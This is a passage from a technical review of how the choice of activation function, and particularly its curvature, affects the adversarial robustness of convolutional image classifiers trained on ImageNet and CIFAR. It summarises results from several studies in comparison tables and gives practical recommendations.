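To separate these two effects, Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and changed only the gradient computation. They used ReLU in every forward pass, but in the backward pass they replaced its slope with that of Parametric Softplus for the attack, the weight update, or both. The finished network was an ordinary ReLU network in each case, so any difference in robustness had to come from training.

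The training attack was PGD-1, which takes a single step as large as the maximum perturbation, 4/255. This version of PGD needs the least computation, and training with it takes only about 1.5 times as long as normal training. The test attack was PGD-200, which is much stronger and takes 200 steps of 1/255.

| Smooth slope in the backward pass | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
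| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using better gradients for the attack during training raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, as training with a stronger attack also does. A separate test supports the idea that better gradients strengthen the attack. When PGD-1 used the smooth slope, accuracy under attack fell from 16.9% to 12.9% for a normally trained ResNet-50 and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one.

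In adversarial training, better gradients for the weight update improved both accuracies and reduced the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. In normal training, they raised clean accuracy only from 76.8% to 77.0%. ReLU's kink therefore seems to hurt adversarial training more than normal training, mostly through the weight update rather than the attack.

Xie and colleagues also tried to improve the ReLU network with more computation. Training with two attack steps instead of one added 0.6 points of robust accuracy. Doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8. They concluded that longer training can't make up for poor gradients. That conclusion is doubtful because robust accuracy also falls late in training from robust overfitting, which has nothing to do with gradient quality, and early stopping might have prevented the drop.

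### Using smooth functions throughout

The gains grew when smooth functions replaced ReLU in the forward pass as well. Parametric Softplus improved the least of the smooth functions in the ImageNet experiment, reaching 38.7% robust accuracy. SiLU was the best, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy, against 33.0% and 68.8% for ReLU. Its 9.3-point gain in robust accuracy was larger than the 6.4 points from making the ReLU network three times as deep.

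With adversarial training, clean accuracy was 7.1 points lower for SiLU and 8.0 points lower for ReLU than the 76.8% of the normally trained ReLU network. SiLU's drop should be measured against a normally trained SiLU network, but the paper gives no clean accuracy for one.

Smoothness is not the only difference between these functions and ReLU. They also respond to negative inputs, where ReLU is always zero. Xie and colleagues therefore designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and

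x − (1/α) · log(αx + 1)

for positive ones. Its slope starts at 0 and rises continuously towards 1. SmoothReLU reached 40.3% robust and 69.4% clean accuracy, so most of the gain does not depend on the response to negative inputs. The comparison has one small flaw: α is a trainable number in each layer, which gives the SmoothReLU network a little more freedom than the ReLU network.

A further control worked in the opposite direction, by adding a kink to a smooth function. The exponential linear unit (ELU) equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope just below zero is α, so it is smooth only if α = 1. A variant called CELU uses α(e^(x/α) − 1) for negative inputs. It levels off at the same minimum, −α, but its slope is continuous for every α. The robust accuracies under PGD-200 were:

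| α | Jump in ELU's slope at zero | ELU | CELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 40.8% | 41.2% |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 39.1% | 40.8% |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 34.9% | 40.9% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 33.2% | 40.6% |

The paper's most persuasive evidence comes from comparing ELU with CELU at different values of α. ELU's robust accuracy fell steadily as the jump in its derivative at zero grew, while CELU, which has no such jump, stayed within about half a point of its best result. At α = 2, ELU's jump is as large as ReLU's, and its robust accuracy was almost the same as ReLU's 33.0%.

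Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the SiLU network's measured robustness. The network's accuracy was 48.7% under PGD-5, 43.7% under PGD-10, 42.7% under PGD-50 and 42.3% under PGD-200, so the attack had practically converged. A budget of 16/255 defeated the network completely, as expected when gradients are not masked. Smooth functions also give the attacker better gradients at test time, so if PGD-200 overestimates either network's robustness, it is more likely to be that of the ReLU network.

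### Results on CIFAR-10

The advantage was much less consistent on smaller images, even in Xie and colleagues' experiments. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with a one-step attack, and tested it with AutoAttack. Compared with ReLU, Softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU raised it by 0.7, with similar clean accuracy. But SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, was significantly worse than ReLU, and so was ELU.

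SiLU and ELU also fitted the training images less well than ReLU, with training errors 4.1 and 10.6 points higher, respectively. Overfitting would have produced a low training error with poor test accuracy, so the optimisation itself must have gone badly. Xie and colleagues noted that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings and left the search for better ones to later work.

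Gowal and colleagues compared six activation functions in a WRN-28-10 trained with ten attack steps, both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 additional images that a normally trained classifier had labelled. Leaky ReLU, one of the six, has a kink like ReLU but keeps a small slope for negative inputs. They measured robust accuracy under a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

| Activation | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
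|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Leaky ReLU | 85.21% | 51.00% | 90.77% | 58.55% |
| SiLU | 85.60% | 51.40% | 91.03% | 59.54% |
| GELU | 85.67% | 50.66% | 91.09% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | 83.59% | 50.61% | 89.87% | 57.83% |
| ELU | 81.87% | 49.20% | 89.13% | 56.48% |

SiLU was the most robust activation function both with and without extra images. With them, it was 1.13 points more robust than ReLU, far more than the variation between seeds. Without them, its lead was 0.6 points according to the paper's table, although the text gives 0.8. A lead of 0.6 points is suggestive but not conclusive, because results varied between runs and the SiLU result came from the better of two networks.

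Results for the other functions do not support a general preference for smoothness. Leaky ReLU beat Softplus and ELU in both settings, although it is not smooth. GELU was level with ReLU on CIFAR-10 alone and almost a point ahead with extra images. ELU was worse than ReLU on every measure, by 1.6 points of robust accuracy and 3.0 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone, and by 1.9 and 1.8 points with extra images. Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU remains a good choice, but used SiLU in their best networks.

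### The effect of the training recipe

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier comparisons had depended on the training settings, especially weight decay. To compare ReLU with SiLU, GELU and Softplus, they first chose the best of three weight decays (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005) for each function. They then trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and averaged the results over several runs.

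Under their basic recipe, 100 epochs of TRADES with β = 6, ReLU was at least as robust as the smooth functions in most combinations of dataset and network size. Their advanced recipe extended training to 400 epochs, used larger batches, averaged the weights over the course of training, and began the attack with larger steps. They tested this recipe only on CIFAR-10, where the smooth functions, particularly SiLU, were more robust than ReLU.

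Huang and colleagues also found that exempting batch normalisation's scale and shift from weight decay was crucial for the smooth functions. Batch normalisation, which residual networks normally contain, adjusts each channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Weight decay usually shrinks the scale and shift along with all the other weights.

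A likely reason is that ReLU keeps its shape when its input shrinks. Halving the input halves the output, and the next normalisation can undo that. SiLU, however, is almost the straight line x/2 for inputs near zero. If weight decay makes the scales small, most inputs fall in this nearly straight region, and the network loses much of its ability to represent the complicated boundaries that adversarial training requires. This would also fit the high training error of Xie and colleagues' SiLU network on CIFAR-10, though nobody has shown that weight decay caused it.

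### Robots and recent comparisons

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether improvements from image benchmarks carry over to robots. In one experiment, a small convolutional network learned to steer a car from camera images, with training budgets from 0 to 8/255. Each trained network drove 400 times in a simulator, in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions, and the researchers counted how often it left the road. The networks with SiLU drove worse than the same network with its original activation function. At the larger budgets, no network drove safely, with or without SiLU. The experiment measured ordinary driving, so it can't show whether SiLU made the network more robust to attacks.

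In another experiment, networks used laser scans to choose one of seven movements for a mobile robot. Safety-domain training, the method used here, provides a mathematical guarantee that the robot will not drive into an obstacle in front of it. Lechner and colleagues used ELU because the method's calculations can't handle SiLU, which dips below zero before rising. In the second-smallest of four networks, at the mildest level of guarantee, ELU lowered validation accuracy from 78.6% to 53.5%. It also lowered accuracy with normal training, from 84.7% to 72.5%. ELU was evidently a poor match for this network and its settings even without the guarantee, so the result provides little evidence about smoothness in adversarial training.

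Dang and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons that vary both the activation function and the strength of the training attack. They trained 66 networks, covering eleven activation functions, three attack strengths and two learning-rate schedules. They recommend ReLU if the learning rate is fixed, a smooth function called TELU if it varies, and CELU if the training attack is strong. Problems with their evaluation make the accuracies unreliable, so these recommendations still need to be confirmed with AutoAttack.

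Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They used three established training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to train networks with smooth activation functions that varied in how sharply they bend near zero, then tested the networks with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy rose and then fell as the bend became sharper, so a smooth function can still bend too gently or too sharply. They trained each network only once, but the pattern recurred across methods and datasets.

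### Why the results differ

The number of attack steps in training explains part of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues used one step on ImageNet and found a gain of 9.3 points from SiLU, while Gowal and colleagues used ten steps on CIFAR-10 and found a gain of about one point or less. More steps can compensate for poor gradients, because the attack recomputes the gradient after each small move. In Gowal and colleagues' ReLU networks, robust accuracy rose from 47.8% with two steps to 50.8% with ten and 51.3% with sixteen. A smooth function therefore has less room to improve on ReLU when the training attack is strong.

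This can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues also used a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, and SiLU did worse than ReLU there. In their backward-pass experiment, better gradients for the weight update added 2.8 points, while better gradients for the attack added only 1.5. Extra attack steps can replace only the gain from better attack gradients.

The dataset may matter because it determines what limits robustness. Better weight updates should help a network that struggles to fit its attacked training images more than one that already fits them and fails mainly on new images. Robust generalization gaps are large on CIFAR-10, which would explain the small effect there. The larger lead of SiLU and GELU over ReLU with 500,000 extra images is consistent with this explanation. But Softplus and ELU fell further behind ReLU with the extra images, and robust overfitting also occurs on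 ImageNet. The studies that used ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also differed in network, budget and recipe, so they can't isolate the effect of the dataset.

The evidence is strongest for the training recipe. Huang and colleagues used the same dataset and number of attack steps in both of their recipes, but the ranking of ReLU and SiLU still changed. They altered several settings at once, so it is unclear whether longer training, weight averaging or something else was responsible. Gowal and colleagues trained all six functions with the same settings, including a weight decay common for ReLU networks, so they may have underestimated the smooth ones.

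Another possibility is that smoothness is only a stand-in for curvature, or how sharply a function bends, as *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) and Yu and colleagues propose in different ways. The ELU experiment shows that a kink can do harm on ImageNet with one-step training, but the results for tanh, Softplus and ELU suggest that functions without a kink are not all equally good.

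### What to try first

SiLU is the best first replacement for ReLU in a convolutional network. It came first on ImageNet, in both of Gowal and colleagues' comparisons, and under Huang and colleagues' advanced recipe. It is very easy to try, but it should be used with a training attack of about ten steps, a long schedule with weight averaging, and no weight decay on the batch normalisation scales and shifts. With a short, basic recipe, ReLU is the safer choice. GELU is a reasonable second candidate if there is plenty of training data.

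The ReLU network needs the same recipe and its own search over weight decay, for instance over the three values Huang and colleagues tried. The two networks' accuracy on attacked training images is worth comparing before their test results. If the SiLU network fits those images clearly less well than the ReLU network, as Xie and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, its settings are probably wrong and a low test accuracy is weak evidence about the function itself.

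On CIFAR-10, a realistic gain under AutoAttack is between half a point and slightly more than one point, and confirming it takes about five runs of each network. On ImageNet, the gain may be much larger with one-step training, and a few runs would then be enough. If there is enough compute for a multi-step attack, it is worth repeating the comparison with one before relying on the nine-point figure.

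## Setting the curvature of the activation function

Softplus, SiLU and GELU are all smooth, yet their results under adversarial training differ by several points, and none of them beats ReLU in every experiment. Smoothness alone may therefore matter less than how sharply a function bends. Smooth functions lie between a straight line, which does not bend, and ReLU, which has a kink. Changing one number in their formulas can move them towards either end.

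### Calculating maximum curvature

Maximum curvature, max |σ''|, is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of the activation function σ. It is the fastest rate at which the function's slope changes. Parametric Softplus, (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)), has the slope s(αx), where s is the sigmoid function. Its second derivative is

σ''(x) = α · s(αx) · (1 − s(αx))

The product s · (1 − s) reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 0, where s = 1/2. The maximum curvature of parametric Softplus is therefore α/4.

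Parametric Swish has a steepness β, which has nothing to do with the β in TRADES:

σ(x) = x · s(βx)

σ''(x) = β · s(βx) · (1 − s(βx)) · [2 + βx · (1 − 2s(βx))]

At x = 0 the bracket equals 2 and the second derivative equals β/2. Away from zero, s · (1 − s) shrinks, and the bracket shrinks too because x and 1 − 2s have opposite signs. Far from zero the second derivative becomes slightly negative, but its absolute value stays well below β/2, so β/2 is the maximum. For GELU, the second derivative is φ(x) · (2 − x²), where φ is the normal density, and it peaks at 2φ(0), or about 0.80.

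| Function | Maximum curvature |
|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.25 |
| SiLU (Swish with β = 1) | 0.5 |
| GELU | 0.80 |
| ELU with α = 1 | 1 |
| Softplus with α = 10 | 2.5 |
| Swish with β = 10 | 5 |
| ReLU | infinite |

The slope of Softplus and Swish goes from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive inputs, whatever the value of α or β. When the maximum curvature is higher, the slope makes this change over a narrower range of inputs.

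Both families also have a property that complicates every comparison. Multiplying the input by k has the same effect as multiplying the steepness by k and then scaling the output:

σ(kx; α) = k · σ(x; kα)

Doubling the input to every hidden unit and halving the weights on its output has exactly the same effect as doubling the activation function's curvature. Low curvature therefore doesn't limit what such a network can represent. It can still affect what the network learns, because the initial weights and weight decay favour some input scales over others. The best curvature may therefore depend on the training recipe.

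### Low curvature and the robust generalization gap

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues gave a reason to expect that gentle bends help. Take a classifier with a single output f(x), which is negative for the correct class and equals −c at the image x. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the pixels. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If a second-order approximation holds near x, an attacker who moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r raises f by at most ‖g‖r + νr²/2. To reach the decision boundary at f = 0, the attacker must move it by at least

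r = (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is close to 0, 0.73 when ν = 1, and 0.5 when ν = 4. Higher input curvature lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

The activation function enters through the Hessian. For a two-layer network, f(x) = Σ vᵢ · σ(wᵢ·x), the input Hessian is

Σ vᵢ · σ''(wᵢ·x) · wᵢwᵢᵀ

so a larger σ'' allows a larger ν. The argument keeps the weights, the gradient and the margin c fixed, although training with another activation function would change all three. Singla and colleagues offered it as an intuition and did not claim a proof. They did find larger eigenvalues in adversarially trained ResNet-18s whose activation functions had higher curvature.

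Their main experiment used ten attack steps in training and PGD-20 with five restarts in testing. They set aside a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images to choose an early-stopped checkpoint. Two of the functions were new to this comparison: Mish, x · tanh(log(1 + eˣ)), which resembles SiLU, and LiSHT, x · tanh(x), which is closer to |x| than to ReLU.

| Activation | Maximum curvature | Attacked training images, last epoch | Attacked test images, last epoch | Gap (points) | Attacked test images, early stopping |
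|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.1 | 50.31% |
| ReLU | infinite | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.2 | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.1 | 50.15% |
| Mish | about 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 7.8 | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 49.41% |

Among the smooth functions, the robust generalization gap shrank steadily as curvature decreased, but networks with smaller gaps were not necessarily more robust. SiLU's gap was 26 points smaller than ReLU's because its accuracy on attacked training images was 26 points lower, and its test accuracy was also slightly lower. With early stopping, ReLU reached 51.06% and SiLU 49.41%, a difference of 1.65 points, which is much larger than the usual variation between seeds.

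Low curvature acts here as a regulariser that keeps the network from fitting its training images closely, which reduces robust overfitting. SiLU lost only 0.5 points between its best checkpoint and the last epoch, compared with 1.8 for ReLU and 3.1 for LiSHT. The benefit is larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. There, SiLU ended training with 24.3% robust accuracy and ReLU with 18.8%. Early stopping removed that advantage as well (25.8% for SiLU and 25.9% for ReLU), though SiLU kept a lead of about one point in clean accuracy.

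Changing only the steepness of Swish gives a cleaner test, because the type of function stays the same. These are the CIFAR-10 results at the last epoch:

| β | Maximum curvature | Attacked training images | Attacked test images | Gap (points) | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% | 1.8 | 73.57% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.2 | 80.55% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% | 20.1 | 83.39% |
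| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% | 33.1 | 84.48% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% | 38.6 | 83.57% |

Robust test accuracy rose at every step, even as the gap grew from 2 to 39 points. The steepest function had the largest gap and the best robust accuracy. With early stopping, it beat ReLU by 0.33 points under attack and by 1.24 points on clean images. The 0.33-point difference could easily be due to the seed.

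The same pattern appeared with leaky ReLU, which is not smooth. Leaky ReLU has slope k for negative inputs and no second derivative at its kink, so Singla and colleagues used the difference in slope, |1 − k|, as an approximate curvature. Lowering k from 0.5 to −0.2 widened the gap from 4.0 to 37.7 points, while robust test accuracy stayed between 48.2% and 49.6%. An activation function therefore does not have to be smooth to regularise adversarial training.

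This approximate curvature measures how much the slope changes in total, so it is not on the same scale as max |σ''|. SiLU and ReLU would both score 1. The Swish experiment instead varied how abruptly the slope changes. In both cases, the network fitted its training images less closely when its activation function was nearer to a straight line over the inputs it received.

The regularising effect also seems to matter less in wide networks. Singla and colleagues trained 28-layer WRNs of different widths without early stopping. SiLU at width factor 4 matched ReLU at width factor 15, but the widest ReLU networks did as well as the best SiLU ones.

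### A peak between 4 and 10 on CIFAR

Yu and colleagues extended the search to much higher curvatures. Their Recursive Curvature-Tunable Activation Family (RCT-AF) starts with parametric Softplus and makes each further function by multiplying x by the derivative of the one before:

σₙ₊₁(x) = x · σₙ'(x)

The derivative of Softplus is the sigmoid, so the first step gives parametric Swish. A second step gives a function whose curvature has more peaks and troughs. Differentiating the rule twice gives σₙ₊₁'' = 2σₙ'' + x · σₙ''', and the last term is zero at x = 0. Each step therefore doubles the curvature at zero, from α/4 to α/2 to α. Researchers can choose α for each function so that functions of different shapes have the same maximum curvature.

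Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three functions at every whole value of α from 1 to 50, using DAJAT, a training method that relies on image augmentation. The three curves of accuracy under AutoAttack differed considerably when plotted against α, but nearly coincided when plotted against maximum curvature, up to a curvature of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until the curvature reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined.

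The Swish version peaked in the same range with TRADES and with DKL, a method that rearranges the KL divergence in the TRADES penalty. It also peaked there for a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Each setting was run only once, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain, but the rise and fall appears across many neighbouring values.

With DAJAT on CIFAR-10, the network with a Swish curvature of 7 (β = 14) did far better than those with standard functions:

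| Activation | Maximum curvature | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish with β = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Mish | about 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |

The paper lists Mish's curvature as 0.362, but its second derivative at zero is 0.64. With that correction, the robustness ranking of SiLU, Mish and GELU follows their order of curvature. ELU does not fit this pattern, since it bends more sharply than all three and was the least robust. It levels off at −1 for negative inputs, while the others return to zero, so maximum curvature seems to help predict robustness only among functions of similar shape.

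The 3.4-point lead over ReLU is also much larger than the 0.33 points in Singla and colleagues' experiment. The steepness differed slightly between the two experiments, but the training methods differed far more. Training with strong augmentation may limit the overfitting that high curvature otherwise encourages, though neither study tested this.

The two studies do not conflict on where robust accuracy peaks. Singla and colleagues' Swish experiment stopped at a curvature of 5, inside the range that Yu and colleagues later identified, and test accuracy was still rising at that point. Singla and colleagues based their preference for low curvature on the gap between training and test accuracy. Someone choosing a network needs high accuracy on new images, and moderately high curvature improved it in both studies.

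A third group, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), found a similar rise and fall. Their paper, *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, first varied the shape of activation functions in normally trained networks under weak attacks. They repeated the experiment with ten-step adversarial training and AutoAttack for the version published in 2022. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had about 44% robust accuracy with plain Softplus, 47.5% with SiLU and 48% with ReLU. Steeper versions of Softplus and Swish both exceeded 49%. The best steepness was about 5, which is a curvature of only 2.5 for Swish. The evidence for an intermediate optimum on CIFAR-10 is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact limits of 4 and 10.

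### Curvature in the pixels and in the weights

Yu and colleagues explained the decline at high curvature using the weight Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, rather than the input Hessian. The weight Hessian describes how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. Earlier research has linked flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, to better generalization.

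Consider a network with one hidden layer, output f, target y and squared loss (f − y)²/2. For the weight that connects pixel j to hidden unit i, the diagonal element of the weight Hessian is

(vᵢ · σ'(zᵢ) · xⱼ)² + (f − y) · vᵢ · σ''(zᵢ) · xⱼ²

where zᵢ is the unit's input and vᵢ its output weight. The first term depends on the slope of the activation function. The second depends on its curvature, multiplied by the network's error. Adversarial training leaves large errors on the training images for much of its course, so the curvature term can remain important.

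Both Hessians contain σ''. The input Hessian concerns how far an attacker must move one image while the weights stay fixed, whereas the weight Hessian concerns how sensitive the training loss is to the weights, which bears on how well the network will handle new images. The input argument implies that the lowest possible curvature is best, but the Swish results contradict this as a rule for choosing a network. The weight argument can explain why very high curvature does harm, but the poor results at low curvature need another explanation.

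Yu and colleagues proposed that an activation function with too little curvature is so nearly linear that it limits the network's capacity. This cannot be a strict limit for Softplus and Swish, because their rescaling property lets the network offset low curvature by enlarging the inputs to its units. More likely, training does not enlarge these inputs enough. This would agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that SiLU needs the batch normalisation scales to be exempt from weight decay.

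As evidence for their mechanism, Yu and colleagues measured the root mean square of the diagonal elements of the weight Hessian. It was lowest at curvatures between 4 and 10, which matches the range of best robustness. But they measured it in normally trained networks, where the errors are different, so measuring it in the adversarially trained networks would be a more direct test. The measure also depends on how a network distributes its scale between layers, so two networks that make identical predictions can have different values.

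An earlier paper, *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), predicted that a sharper bend should always generalise better, with no peak. It used parametric Softplus with inputs clipped to the range from −γ/α to γ/α, and based the prediction on an upper bound on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of networks can fit random labels. The bound falls as α rises and the bend sharpens. However, raising α also tightens the clipping. With the paper's γ of about 66.7, the limit is 6.7 at α = 10 and 0.67 at α = 100. Any benefit might therefore come from the clipping, and the later decline above a curvature of 10 shows that a sharper bend is not always better.

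### The opposite order on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, was 3.6 points more robust than Softplus with α = 10, whose curvature is 2.5. On CIFAR-10, the results of Yu and colleagues would predict the reverse. Two other functions in the ImageNet experiment also fit the CIFAR pattern badly:

- The maximum curvature of SmoothReLU equals its trainable α, which started at 400, yet the network was 1.6 points more robust than the one with Softplus.
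- The maximum curvature of CELU is 1/α. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowered robust accuracy by only half a point.

None of the functions had a fixed curvature between 4 and 10, so the experiment does not rule out a peak there. It does show that a higher curvature is not reliably better at curvatures below such a peak.

The single attack step in Xie and colleagues' training seems a natural explanation, since a gentle bend helps the starting gradient stay valid over one large step. But in their one-step training on CIFAR-10, Softplus beat ReLU, while SiLU did worse. They did not state the α they used for Softplus, but it was probably 10 again, since plain Softplus did poorly in the other CIFAR-10 comparisons.

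Dai and colleagues give another reason to doubt this explanation. They trained with ten attack steps on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 224 by 224 pixel images and a perturbation budget of 0.031. SiLU again had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, at 64.1%, compared with 60.5% for ReLU. Plain Softplus, which has half SiLU's curvature, had the lowest, at 54.8%. Too little curvature evidently reduces robustness on these images too, but the best curvature may be lower than on CIFAR.

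Differences in the scale of the units' inputs could explain some of this, because the same function acts like a sharper one when its inputs are larger. Xie and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 on ImageNet, a fifth of the value in Singla and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, which may have left the inputs larger. Nobody has compared the input scales of these networks. Until someone does, or tests the full range of curvatures on ImageNet, the range from 4 to 10 is supported only on CIFAR.

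### Letting training choose the shape

Instead of fixing the steepness in advance, training can adjust it along with the weights. Dai and colleagues added a single steepness parameter that all the units in a network shared. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, training settled on these values in the published version:

| Function | Network | Learned steepness | Maximum curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | ResNet-18 | 9.38 | 4.7 |
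| Swish | WRN-28-10 | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Softplus | ResNet-18 | 27.34 | 6.8 |
| Softplus | WRN-28-10 | 39.77 | 9.9 |

All four curvatures lie in the range that Yu and colleagues reported four years later. This agreement is weak confirmation, because training adjusts the parameter to reduce the loss on attacked training images, and steeper functions fit those images better whether or not they help on new ones. The learned steepness of Swish was also about twice the fixed value that had worked best.

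Training the slope can reduce robustness, as it did for parametric ReLU, a leaky ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs. Among fixed slopes, zero gave the best robust accuracy, which makes the function an ordinary ReLU. Training instead led to slopes of −0.41 and −0.46, and the resulting networks were less robust than the ReLU ones by 1.2 points for the ResNet-18 and 3.4 points for the WRN-28-10.

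Learning the steepness of Swish was more successful. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and the synthetic data are six million images from a generative model fitted to CIFAR-10:

| Network and data | ReLU | SiLU | Swish, learned steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.5% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 with synthetic data | 53.7% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
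| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 with synthetic data | 59.3% | 55.1% | 60.4% |
| VGG-16 (a plain convolutional network), CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 43.1% | 42.5% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 23.5% | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 60.5% | 64.1% | 62.4% |

The learned version beat SiLU in five of the seven settings, by as much as 5.3 points. The SiLU networks could have represented the same solutions because of the rescaling property, so they must have done worse because of training. Each result comes from one seed, and Dai and colleagues used the test images to choose checkpoints in the 2021 experiments, so differences of less than a point mean little.

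Their most robust networks used a function with a second trainable parameter, b:

PSSiLU(x) = x · (s(βx) − b) / (1 − b)

A positive b makes the output positive for strongly negative inputs. With synthetic data, PSSiLU raised robust accuracy to 62.0% on the WRN-28-10, 2.7 points above ReLU, and to 58.2% on the ResNet-18, 4.5 points above ReLU. With a penalty on b, training reduced b to zero, which turns PSSiLU back into Swish. PSSiLU still beat Swish with a learned steepness by 1.6 and 3.0 points on the two networks. Dai and colleagues suggested that the extra parameter helps the optimisation reach a better minimum. Because the final functions belong to the same family, repeated runs would be needed to establish this.

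Without extra images, PSSiLU's advantage on the WRN-28-10 disappeared once the ReLU baseline improved. The table in the published version shows ReLU ahead, with 51.95% against 51.47%, although the text still gives PSSiLU a lead of 2.28 points. That figure matches the 2021 results, in which the ReLU network had only 45.98%. The 2021 version used a cosine learning-rate schedule, which Gowal and colleagues had found harmful without extra data, while the 2022 version describes a schedule with stepwise cuts.

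On the full ImageNet dataset, Peng and colleagues (2023) found fixed functions preferable. They trained a ResNet-50 with a fast, one-step form of adversarial training and tested it with PGD-10:

| Activation | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 58.19% | 34.07% | 14.68% |
| Swish, learned steepness | 56.38% | 33.76% | 15.40% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 33.12% | 14.80% |
| PSSiLU | 57.43% | 32.22% | 13.71% |
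| ReLU | 56.05% | 30.59% | 12.62% |

Swish with a learned steepness performed almost the same as SiLU at the usual perturbation budget of 4/255 and better at 8/255. SiLU's clearest advantage was 1.8 points of clean accuracy. PSSiLU, the best function on CIFAR-10 with synthetic data, did worse than SiLU on every measure.

In *Unifying Robust Activation Functions for Reduced Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), Alemany, Worthington and colleagues used an adjustable function much less like ReLU, the generalized gamma function, which rises smoothly from zero to a peak and falls back to zero. They set its parameters by hand and tested it in LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network. On MNIST, the network was more robust to PGD with this function than with ReLU, SiLU-type functions or tanh, both with and without adversarial training. The function also lengthened training by about 25%.

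These results provide little evidence about curvature in modern networks. Alemany and colleagues did not report adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and did not use AutoAttack. A bump is also almost flat away from its centre, so PGD may have failed because it had no usable gradient. Their curvature values do not match max |σ''|, since they give 1.91 for tanh, for which max |σ''| is 0.77.

For CIFAR-sized images, Swish with a fixed β of about 10 is a sensible starting point, with 5 and 15 as alternatives to try on attacked validation images. Early stopping is especially important with such a steep function, because the network fits the training images so closely. On ImageNet, SiLU is the better first choice. Adjustable Swish is modestly slower than ReLU and uses more memory. When Yu and colleagues timed 20 epochs of normal training, ReLU took 5.9 minutes and 0.73 gigabytes, adjustable Swish took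 6.9 minutes and 1.25 gigabytes, and adjustable Softplus took 6.3 minutes and 0.99 gigabytes. Softplus was almost as robust as Swish at the same curvature.

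## Choosing the depth, width and blocks of a convolutional network

Changing a network's depth (the number of layers), width (the number of channels in each layer) or block layout usually changes its size too, so a fair test compares a new design with an ordinary network of the same size.

### Why attacked images call for a larger network

The failure of Mądry and colleagues' small networks suggested that fitting attacked images takes more capacity than fitting clean ones. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem about a related effect. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If the constant is small, small perturbations can't move the output far. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input values,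 and that its error is smaller than the noise in the labels, so it has memorised some of that noise. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L then satisfies

L ≥ √(nd / p)

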